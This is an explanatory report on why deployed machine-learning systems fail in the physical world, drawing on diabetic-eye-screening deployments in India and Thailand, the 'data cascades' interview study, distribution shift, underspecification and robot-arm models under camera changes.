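# How machine-learning systems fail after deployment in the physical world

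## What does it mean for a deployed machine-learning system to fail?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to examples instead of writing rules by hand. Engineers test the model on examples not used in the fitting. If the results are good enough, they deploy it, meaning they connect it to live inputs and let its outputs affect people or equipment. Many models pass the test and then do badly in clinics or on roads, without anyone attacking them. Error rates alone don't determine whether a deployed model has failed. A model can keep the error rates it had in the laboratory and still become nearly useless, and it can make a mistake that harms nobody because a later step compensates for it.

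Screening for diabetic eye disease is a convenient example because the developers of one system have published details of nearly every stage. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness. A clinic photographs the retina, someone grades the photograph, and patients with signs of disease go on to see a specialist. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can do the grading, and in some places this is now routine. Subash (2026), in *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness*, reports that Oman's national programme has screened more than 43,000 patients and picked out about 30% of them for specialist examination.

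### From the photograph to the referral

A pipeline is the whole chain from collecting data, through training, to the model's output and the action someone takes on it. The pipeline for Google's eye-screening system began with 128,175 photographs. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) reports that these came from EyePACS, a screening service in the United States, and from three eye hospitals in India. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded the images for severity, with three to seven grades per image. The majority view became the ground truth, the label that developers treat as correct.

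Ground-truth labels can be wrong. Sixteen of the graders saw enough images twice for the team to measure their consistency, and on average they agreed with their own earlier judgement about whether a patient needed referral 94% of the time. A label may also rest on a proxy, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, is hard to judge from a flat photograph, so the graders looked for hard exudates (fatty deposits) near the centre instead.

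This network had 22 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each image, the training program compared the network's output with the ophthalmologists' grade and changed the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It went through the images many times. The team used 80% of the images for this and 20% for tuning choices such as when to stop training. For a new photograph, the finished model produces a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

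Doctors and engineers describe that trade with a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. Precision, which medicine calls the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are ill. Gulshan and colleagues set one threshold to give 97% sensitivity on the development images. They then ran the model on photographs not used in its development, 9,963 from EyePACS and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Sensitivity was 97.5% on the EyePACS photographs and 96.1% on the French ones, and specificity was 93.4% and 93.9%.

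Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, report that the deployed system has screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye without widening the pupil. If none is clear enough to grade, they put in drops and try again. The clinic refers a patient if, in at least one eye, the model finds moderate or worse retinopathy or macular oedema, or cannot grade the image. Where a nurse runs the screening, as in the eleven Thai clinics that Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, her last step is to tell the patient whether to see a specialist.

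A patient whose screening finds disease that needs referral still has to go to a specialist clinic. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports a trial that the school ran with a Tanzanian medical centre, involving 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those who needed referral, 35.9% of the group with AI-supported screening reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group with standard screening. Nearly two thirds of the patients in the AI group who needed referral still did not reach a clinic in that time, which a test on stored photographs could not have measured.

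### What a test score assumes

Here x is the input and y is the right answer. In eye screening, x is the brightness of every pixel in the photograph, and y is whether the patient has disease that needs referral. Each measured property in x, such as the brightness of one pixel, is called a feature. P(x, y) is the probability that a particular input and a particular answer occur together. Expecting a test score to hold in the clinic assumes that test cases and live cases are independent draws from the same P(x, y).

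Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that real deployments often violate this assumption, and that the violation is hard to see. Live cases arrive without ground truth, so a clinic cannot simply recompute the score to see whether it has dropped. The original score may also be too high if the developers reused the same test set over many rounds of improvement.

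Fresh labels cost money, but Brant and colleagues paid for them. About once a quarter, they drew some 400 images at random and had ophthalmologists grade them again. Across 4,537 patients at 45 sites, the model's sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. These results are good, but they have two limitations. The analysis included only images on which the three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest. It also included only gradable photographs, and the model rejected 20.9% of images as ungradable, while the human graders rejected 13.1%.

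Algorithms built for the same task can differ widely in accuracy, so a good result for one doesn't show that another will work well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several algorithms in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

### When live data differ from test data

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. If the difference develops over time, through changes in instruments, surroundings or human behaviour, it is called drift. Because P(x, y) equals P(y given x) times P(x), it helps to ask which factor has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) defines the kinds of shift in roughly those terms.

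Sometimes only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relation between input and answer stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. New cameras are a common physical cause. In Thailand's national eye-screening programme, the cameras ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, so the same retina could produce quite different pixels at different clinics. This can hurt performance even though the right answer for any given photograph is unchanged, because training fits the function only where there were examples. Castro and colleagues note that nothing guarantees how a model will perform on kinds of variation missing from its training data.

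The frequency of outcomes can also change, P(y), which goes by the name of label shift or, in medicine, prevalence shift. A hospital clinic sees more disease than a village screening day. In the data of Gulshan and colleagues, 14.6% of the gradable French hospital images showed disease that needed referral, against 7.8% of the American screening images. (In the development set the figure was 28.1%, because the team had deliberately stocked it with diseased eyes.) Sensitivity and specificity can survive such a change, since sensitivity concerns only ill people and specificity only healthy ones. Precision mixes the two groups. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity that screens 1,000 people:

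| | 50 people are ill | 10 people are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 95 | 99 |
| All alerts | 140 | 108 |
| Precision | 32% | 8% |

The model is the same in both columns, and its usefulness has collapsed. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The Indian results follow the formula closely. Brant and colleagues found a precision of 50.7% for severe or worse retinopathy, which 3.7% of the patients had. For the broader category of sight-threatening disease, which 10.1% had, precision was 67.9%, even though specificity was slightly lower. By the same reasoning, the 30% of patients referred in Oman could be mostly ill or mostly healthy, because precision can't be calculated from the referral rate alone.

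Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem. It is 90% in both columns of the table, and a device that flagged nobody would score 95% in the first and 99% in the second. In the Indian comparison of several algorithms, the one with the highest accuracy (88.4%) had a sensitivity of 68.3%, so it missed nearly a third of the people with disease. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that accuracy is among the most frequently used measures in medical image analysis. It adds that a threshold tuned at one prevalence may be wrong at another.

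The remedy is to recalibrate the outputs, which takes only a short calculation if the new prevalence is known. Suppose an output of 0.5 meant even odds of disease in a population where 28.1% had it. At 7.8% prevalence, those odds shrink by a factor of (0.078/0.922) / (0.281/0.719), or about 0.22, so the same photograph now implies an 18% chance of disease. P(y given x) has therefore changed too, a consequence that *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes in its table of shifts. P(x given y), the way ill and healthy eyes look, has stayed the same.

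Recalibration works only because that part stays fixed. In concept shift, the relation P(y given x) itself changes, and counting patients cannot correct for that. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray. A doctor who would have labelled certain such patterns bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might label them COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Administrative decisions can have the same effect. If a health ministry moved the line for referral from moderate to severe retinopathy, many of the correct answers would change even though the retinas had not. Abdelsamea and colleagues call concept shift the most severe form of shift, and Castro and colleagues see little remedy for changed labelling standards except tedious relabelling.

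Real shifts are seldom this simple. A disease may look different from one population to the next, which Abdelsamea and colleagues list separately as conditional shift. A new clinic may also bring a new camera, a new mix of patients and a new grading habit all at once.

### Fault, error and failure

A shift is a difference in data that may or may not cause damage. Engineers describe the damage with a vocabulary that goes back to a joint committee on terminology formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard statement of it. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

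Suppose the developers of a retinal screening network had no training photographs from a certain cheap camera. That gap in the training set is a fault, and it lies dormant until a clinic buys the camera. The network then computes 0.1 for a patient with a diseased retina when it should compute 0.9. The wrong number is an error. The failure occurs when the nurse tells the patient that there is no need to see a specialist.

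Many errors don't change the decision that follows. In the Indian data, the model graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease (the most advanced stage) as moderate. The referral rule also covers moderate cases, so all four still got a referral. This counts as a failure if the system is the classifier alone, but not if it is the whole screening service.

A system can also meet its specification and still fail. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, and they allow that a written specification may describe this badly. For example, if the purchaser asked for 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the model with 8% precision complies, but specialists spend 99 of every 108 appointments on healthy people.

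It also matters whether anyone finds out. When the model rejects a photograph as ungradable, the staff know it and can take another. A confident "no disease" for a diseased eye raises no alarm and the clinic carries on as usual. This is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues call it "unsignaled", and keep "silent" for a system that stops producing any output at all, so the older engineering literature needs some care.)

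A fingerprint on the lens and a doctored image might produce the same wrong value inside the network, but only the doctored image is an attack, which Avižienis and colleagues class as a malicious external fault. Attacks need different defences from accidents because an attacker searches for the weak spot and adapts when someone closes it. Accidental failure, in the broad sense of failure without malice, includes bad luck, but also deliberate decisions to save money that turn out badly and work by people or organisations that lacked the competence for it.

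Five causes account for many of the accidental failures of deployed machine-learning systems. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) describes four of them, based on interviews with practitioners. Physical conditions that developers did not prepare for, such as dust on a lens or wind that shifts a camera, spoil the inputs. Developers who do not know the field discard or "correct" data that they have misread. The people who build a system, supply its data and use it may have conflicting incentives. Organisations hand data on without metadata recording how, when, where and with what equipment the data were collected. The fifth cause, familiar from dependability engineering, is that a failed component's wrong output becomes a fault for whatever relies on it, so failures can spread through a system or from one vehicle to others.

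## What did the study that named four of these causes find?

Four of these five causes come from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 people by video call for about 75 minutes each. The interviewees were building AI for high-stakes domains, where a mistake can affect the safety of living beings. Twenty-three worked in India or mainly on Indian projects, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly in Nigeria.

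The largest group of participants, 19 people, worked on health. Another ten worked on food and farming, seven on environment and climate, seven on credit and finance, four on public safety, two on wildlife conservation, and a few in other areas. The paper's counts by field add up to 54, so the researchers probably counted somebody twice. More than half of the participants worked at startups, and all were developers, technical leads or founders. Many of the stories involve field partners, the people outside a development team who collect its data or use its system on site, but the researchers did not interview any.

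The questions covered where a project's data came from, how the developers judged its quality, what happened when it was bad, who was accountable and what work was rewarded. Earlier research was mostly about Western data scientists cleaning data they already had. Many of these 53 people had to obtain their data from a rural clinic or a forest before they could clean it.

### What counts as a data cascade

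The paper defines data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which leave a project with technical debt. Technical debt is programmers' term for the result of shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Downstream effects appear late in the pipeline, at testing or deployment. The upstream stages are the early ones, when people collect and label the data.

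A cascade differs from an ordinary data error because its effects compound. If someone corrects a wrong label the same afternoon, there is no cascade. But suppose developers train a model on thousands of wrong labels, and it passes their test because the test images contain the same mistakes. If they then spend a year adjusting the model in response to complaints from clinics, each step worsens the consequences of the first mistake.

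Sambasivan and colleagues describe cascades as opaque because developers had no good tools for measuring the quality of a dataset. Developers relied instead on accuracy, precision and similar scores, which measure the whole system and are available only late. Cascades are also delayed, and some went unnoticed for two to three years.

The third property is that cascades are often avoidable, though the evidence for this is thinner. The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models frequently, monitored incoming data, kept clear documentation and worked closely with experts in the field. But the paper gives no figures for this comparison, and those teams may have had more money or better access to experts. The researchers say that avoiding cascades depends on such resources, as well as on relaxed deadlines and stable regulations. They didn't test whether adopting those teams' habits would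 reduce cascades.

### How often people described each cause

At least one cascade came up in the accounts of 49 of the 53 participants (92%), and two or more in those of 24 (45.3%). The paper gives only percentages for the four causes, but they convert to whole numbers of people:

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | 29 (54.7%) | 13 (56.5%) | 6 (42.9%) | 10 (62.5%) |
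| Inadequate knowledge of the field | 23 (43.4%) | 11 (47.8%) | 8 (57.1%) | 4 (25.0%) |
| Conflicting reward systems | 17 (32.1%) | 7 (30.4%) | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (12.5%) |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 11 (20.8%) | 4 (17.4%) | 5 (35.7%) | 2 (12.5%) |

The first column adds up to 80 because many people described more than one cause.

The causes were also discovered in different ways. Physical problems usually showed up as poor performance after deployment. Developers who had misunderstood the field often found out when they finally consulted an expert. Conflicting incentives could show up as a ruined relationship with a partner organisation. People discovered missing documentation mostly by chance, while going through records by hand.

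### Prestige, training and missing data

Sambasivan and colleagues trace all four causes to a habit of treating data work as a chore. New models lead to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to a dataset are hard to track and seldom earn promotion. The paper's title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for good data. Some of them expected "magic" from AI, and some developers responded by tuning their models to score well in demonstrations.

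Education added to the problem. AI courses use toy datasets, which are small and already cleaned, and spend little time on how to design data collection or train the people who label examples. Most of the American participants had specialised in AI at graduate school, and most of those in India and Africa had taught themselves AI after a computer science degree, but neither route had prepared them for this work.

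They needed the preparation because 74% of participants had collected data from scratch, usually through field partners. Some gave up on projects as a result. Most American participants could start from satellite images, sensor readings or public datasets, while most of those in India and Africa had to collect their own data.

That difference may explain part of the regional split in the table. A developer who downloads satellite images doesn't rely on overworked nurses for data, so incentives are less likely to conflict. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most Indian participants also collected their own data, and only 30.4% of them described conflicting rewards, compared with 57.1% in the African group.

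### How reliable the numbers are

Even a perfectly random sample of 53 people would leave a lot of uncertainty. Eleven people described poor documentation, a share of p = 11/53. A standard way to find the range of true shares compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is 53 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 12% to 33%. For conflicting rewards the interval is 21% to 45%, so the order of the bottom two rows may well be an accident of who took part.

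The regional figures are even less certain. For conflicting rewards, the interval is 33% to 79% in the African group and 3% to 36% in the American one. If practitioners in both places were equally likely to report the problem, a gap this large would appear about once in 50 tries (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). But this is the largest gap among the twelve such comparisons the table allows between pairs of regions, so a chance result is more likely than that figure suggests. The difference is worth following up but not established.

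These calculations also assume that the 53 people were independent random draws, but they were not. The researchers recruited through professional networks and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants, and colleagues tend to know the same stories. At least one project, in aquaculture, had two members in the sample, and the paper attributes one quotation to three people jointly. The sample therefore covers fewer than 53 separate projects, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

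Sorting the stories into causes also required judgement. Two researchers read all the transcripts independently and agreed on the categories in discussion. They did not calculate inter-rater reliability, the extent to which people coding separately reach the same result, because they saw codes as part of the process of analysis and not its product. Many qualitative researchers would accept that reason, but it is harder to defend in a paper that publishes percentages derived from the codes. For example, the researchers classified field staff forgetting to reset a GPS app under conflicting reward systems, but another reader might have called it poor training.

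The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described at least one cascade, not the share of systems that failed. The researchers coded each person's experiences, and many participants had worked in several domains. If every project had a 40% chance of a cascade, about 92% of people who had worked on five projects would have met at least one (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). A cascade could also be anything from wasted effort to harm to patients. In a summary, Sambasivan calls the study the first known work to "formalize, measure, and discuss" data cascades, but the researchers measured only how common cascades were among interviewees.

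The researchers asked participants about data for 75 minutes, so it is also unsurprising that they reported data problems. The study had no comparison group, such as developers of ordinary consumer software, so it can't show that high-stakes projects have more data problems. *The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports related complaints from 19 practitioners with projects in South Korea or the United States, whose tasks included reading credit cards and searching for fashion images. They too struggled to get consistent labels from different workers and relied on tacit knowledge that was hard to write down.

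Practitioners who are asked broader questions report data as one difficulty among several. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, combined 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners. Seventeen of the 50 studies reported problems with data quality, and 17 reported unrealistic expectations among customers and managers. Nineteen reported trouble testing models for lack of a clear specification. Only seven reported a mismatch between training data and live data, although physical conditions, which often cause one, are at the top of the 2021 table. Nahar and colleagues warn against treating these frequencies as reliable effect sizes, because a study with a different focus may not mention a problem. Their figures can't rank the causes either, but they show how much a ranking depends on the questions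 asked.

The 2021 study relies entirely on developers' accounts, and travel restrictions kept the researchers from watching anyone at work. Those accounts may be one-sided. In a later paper by the same first author, *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building for places with few resources. The developers blamed poor data on field experts whom they regarded as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, but a nurse might attribute the same bad records to an impossible workload.

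The study still shows that these mechanisms occur, since a few well-described cases would be enough and it has dozens, from three regions and many fields. It is also good evidence of how developers understand their own problems. Failure rates require measurements of working systems, such as the quarterly regrading of eye photographs in Tamil Nadu. The table doesn't establish the relative weight of the causes, partly because some problems are easier to notice than others. If people find documentation gaps mostly by chance, 20.8% may be an undercount. Anyone whose system was new could not have reported physical problems that take three years to appear.

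### What later interviews add

Later interview studies asked different people different questions, and none of those discussed here counted the four causes again. The most recent, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), is based on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. They included people working on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) and on agents (models that act through software instead of only producing answers). Nine of the 16 worked in automotive and other safety-critical AI, so the study covers self-driving development better than it covers agents. It shares some weaknesses with the 2021 study, including recruitment by referral and no measured agreement between coders (a single author did the coding). But it draws no percentages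 from the interviews, and the authors say that their counts of quotations do not indicate frequency.

The gaps between organisations have persisted. Gopinath and colleagues collected accounts in which teams could explain their own stage of the pipeline, but nobody was responsible for the whole of it. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct before anyone noticed it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from interviews in 2025 with 14 practitioners in the European Union about the legal requirements for data. One joked that reconstructing the history of a dataset would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Others said that the teams supplying data did not know what mattered for the model, and that work on data quality went unseen and unrewarded. Three of the four causes from 2021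 thus appear again, this time mostly in large European companies. This suggests that they are not just problems of startups or poorer countries, although the evidence is again people's perceptions, which Wang and colleagues could not check against the companies' systems.

Knowledge of the field also matters. In a better-designed study, *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined eight AI services already in use across seven countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. They interviewed seven domain experts and ten developers, consulted published documents, and asked participants to correct summaries of their own projects. They concluded that human resources were more critical to safe and effective results than technological expertise alone. They selected only live services, so they could not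 compare them with projects that had collapsed. All eight services process language or speech, so the study has little bearing on systems that use cameras.

The biggest change since 2020 is how much of the data comes from other models. In 2024, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 practitioners and specialists in responsible AI at 14 American organisations for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). (Kapania also co-wrote the 2021 study.) Practitioners now used models to generate training examples, write test cases and score outputs, often because real data were scarce or expensive. They mostly validated the results by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" them. Nearly all worked with text, so the findings may not apply to physical systems.

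Gopinath and colleagues describe an automotive engineer whose team used a model to look for bad labels. They trained a first version, ran it on all the training data and looked for examples where its output differed unusually far from the label. Those labels were often wrong, and people corrected them. This method finds mistakes on a scale that human review can't match, but it can miss consistent ones. If annotators always misplace a certain kind of lane marking, the model learns to misplace it too, so its output stays close to the label and nobody checks it. Synthetic data generated from a handful of real samples has a similar weakness, because the new examples cluster around the old ones. But one participant trusted computer-generated depth data more than outdoor measurements, which were unreliable.

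Errors have also become harder to trace. Older self-driving systems had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and engineers could inspect what passed between them. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into driving commands. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem, in which it is hard to tell whether the image, the training data or the network's internal workings caused the car's mistake. With agents, the source of an error may also be in the notes they keep from earlier work. One participant described a coding agent that behaved strangely until someone cleared its memory. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in depth, and Gopinath and colleagues treat that finding as preliminary.

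In their interviews, Gopinath and colleagues found defects spreading even in mature organisations that took data seriously. This challenges one part of the 2021 account, in which Sambasivan and colleagues blamed cascades mostly on neglect and therefore considered them often avoidable. The best example from the interviews concerns vehicle crash records. A product owner explained that a team could examine 10,000 crashes and believe it understood them while lacking the most severe tenth, because those crashes destroy the recording equipment. The product owner estimated that this tenth accounts for 95% of fatal accidents.

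## How do sensors, surroundings and people break a model that passed its tests?

The developers interviewed for the 2021 study mentioned physical conditions more often than any other cause. Three quarters of them captured data with hardware such as cameras or sensors. Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the physical problems into hardware drift, environmental drift and human drift, depending on whether the instruments, the surroundings or people's behaviour had changed.

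### Three kinds of drift

Two developers working on road safety in India said that the slightest movement of a camera could stop their system from detecting traffic violations, and weather alone can move a camera. If a camera turns by one degree, its aim on a road 30 metres away shifts by about half a metre (30 × tan 1° = 0.52). If the software has stored the position of the stop line in the picture, a car that stopped correctly can then appear to be over the line.

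Dirt and wear cause similar problems. A healthcare developer in India said that technical errors got into the data when clinics did not service their eye-screening equipment properly every 12 months. A second developer said that a drop of oil or water blurs a medical image, and that a model can mistake the blur for cancer. Another team measured water consumption with sensors buried in the ground and fitted into pipes, where a slow change in the readings is hard to notice.

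Changes in the surroundings can break a model even when the sensors stay the same. One American developer's model found landslides by comparing before-and-after images. It mistook clouds, new houses, new roads and growing vegetation for landslides because they also made the images differ.

Human drift covers changes in behaviour and in rules. One researcher recalled an acquaintance's medication tracker for older adults, which stopped receiving data from one user a few days before that user died. The model could not account for someone switching off a phone's sensors. The researcher worried that in mental health such a gap might be a sign of worsening illness or suicide risk. Another developer said that a COVID-19 model needed completely different assumptions on day 100 of the pandemic than on day 1. Changes in regulation can also make a feature irrelevant, for example when banking rules affect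 what data a lender captures.

Some kinds of drift are easier to reverse than others. A loose camera causes only covariate shift, which a technician can fix by tightening the bracket. Changes in behaviour or rules often cause concept shift, and then the developers need new labels.

Some of these models were at a disadvantage from their first day in use, so their failures are not all drift in the strict sense of a change over time. Developers usually collected training data in controlled conditions, either in-house or by giving collectors precise specifications, while live data came with fingerprints, shadows, dust and pen marks. Some eye-disease models trained on clean images failed when an image had small specks of dust on it. The developers of a clean-energy model trained it on satellite data from the north-eastern United States and then could not use it at the intended location, which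 had different terrain, clouds and pollution.

Even so, these problems took up to two or three years to appear, longer than those from the other three causes. Part of the delay is probably physical, since cameras take time to work loose and a missed annual service cannot matter in the first year. Live cases also arrive without ground truth, so a model may have been wrong for months before anyone had a reason to check.

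### Why the test score did not show it

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, a hospital might photograph its sickest patients with one particular camera that adds a slight colour tint. A model could learn to identify those patients by the tint, and it would still pass a test that used photographs from the same hospital, because they would have the same tint.

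Even without a misleading pattern of that kind, a good test score may not show what a model has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the parameters' starting values. The retinal classifiers had very similar scores on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

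A model with two parameters can show how this can happen. Suppose a program measures the area of dark spots, *a*, and the sharpness of their edges, *b*, in each retinal photograph. Both are scaled so that a diseased eye gives 1 and a healthy eye gives 0. The model's output is *ua* + *vb*, where *u* and *v* are the parameters, and the clinic refers anyone whose output is above 0.5. In sharp photographs *a* and *b* are always equal, so any *u* and *v* that add up to 1 give perfect results.

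The random starting values of *u* and *v* determine which of these solutions training reaches. At each step, the training program changes *u* in proportion to *a* and *v* in proportion to *b*. Because *a* equals *b* in every training photograph, both parameters change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If *u* starts at 0.5 and *v* at −0.3, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. If the starting values are swapped, so are the final ones.

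Then a clinic's camera goes slightly out of focus. In a diseased eye, the blur leaves 90% of the dark area but only 20% of the edge sharpness, so *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2.

| | Model A (*u* = 0.9, *v* = 0.1) | Model B (*u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy eye, sharp or blurred | 0 | 0 |
| Diseased eye, sharp photograph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diseased eye, blurred photograph | 0.83 | 0.27 |

Model B now misses every diseased eye, and no alarm goes off. A developer who had trained only one of the two models could not have told from the test which one it was.

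Model B's dependence on sharp edges is a shortcut that arose by chance. Some training runs produce a good model, so a developer can train several models, test them on blurred photographs and pick one that does well. But if the training data favour the shortcut, as with the tinted camera, every run is likely to produce a model that relies on it, and the developer needs different data.

### Google's screening system in Thailand

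Thailand's health ministry had set an annual goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, April 2020), the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so meeting the goal would require 13,500 screenings a year per specialist. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

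Beede and colleagues studied what happened when the system arrived in 11 clinics. They visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The method was well suited to finding out what went wrong, but less suited to measuring how often.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a certain standard, to avoid unreliable results. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. In a bright room, pupils shrink, so less of the camera's flash reaches the retina and the picture comes out dark.

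Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. This frustrated nurses, especially when they saw no disease in the rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit images. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that nurses discouraged some patients from taking part because of the travel and the cost.

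Slow internet connections added to the problems because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. The system helped a lot where it worked well, and one nurse used it to screen 1,000 patients on her own.

Beede's team changed the procedure during the study so that an ungradable photograph no longer led automatically to a referral. Specialists began to review these photographs together with the patients' medical records.

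The model itself could still grade accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The trial was prospective, meaning that it enrolled patients first and then recorded the results as they came in. For vision-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the regional specialists who read the same images as a safety measure.

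The trial was published two years after the field study, but it enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme therefore had good accuracy and serious practical problems in the same period, and the trial's good results do not come from a later, repaired version. The trial excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. It referred 31.5% of patients, a total that combines disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

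One hint of change over time comes from a study in Thailand, which Brant and colleagues list in their comparison of earlier work. It followed patients through two rounds of screening over two years. The algorithm's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0% in the first round to 90.1% in the second, while specificity hardly changed. This could be drift, but the second round was smaller (4,148 patients, down from 5,738). If the patients with obvious disease had left for treatment after the first round, the remaining cases would have been harder to detect.

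The programme has since moved from research towards licensing. In October 2024, Google announced that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, who were to seek local regulatory approval and aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. Thailand's share of that target, which Google announced with the company Perceptra in February 2025, is about 1 million. That is 100,000 a year, enough to reach roughly 2% of the 4.5 million patients annually. In November 2026, Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer were promoting AI retinal screening with a target of 4 million people, according to a press release that Sanook published as *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026). The release does not link that plan to Google's system.

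### Robots with a moved camera

In a clinic, the lighting, the camera and the patients all vary at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a model's errors. But a researcher using a simulator can move the camera and keep everything else fixed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. It starts from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many such models succeed more than 90% of the time.

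They varied seven things one at a time, including the camera's position, the lighting and the pose in which the arm starts. Lighting changes affected the colour, direction and highlights of the light, and whether objects cast shadows. The success rates, in percent, for five of the ten models were:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 37.2 |
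| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 43.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 24.8 |

Only some of the changes fit the paper's description of them in its abstract as "modest". Some tests turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, as a knock or a loose bracket might. Others doubled its distance from the scene or swung it up to 75 degrees around, and few people would expect a robot to cope with that unprepared. The averages in the table mix mild and severe changes, so they are a poor guide to what a small bump would do.

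A second camera on the robot's wrist accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with a black frame, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. When they blacked out both views, success fell to nearly zero.

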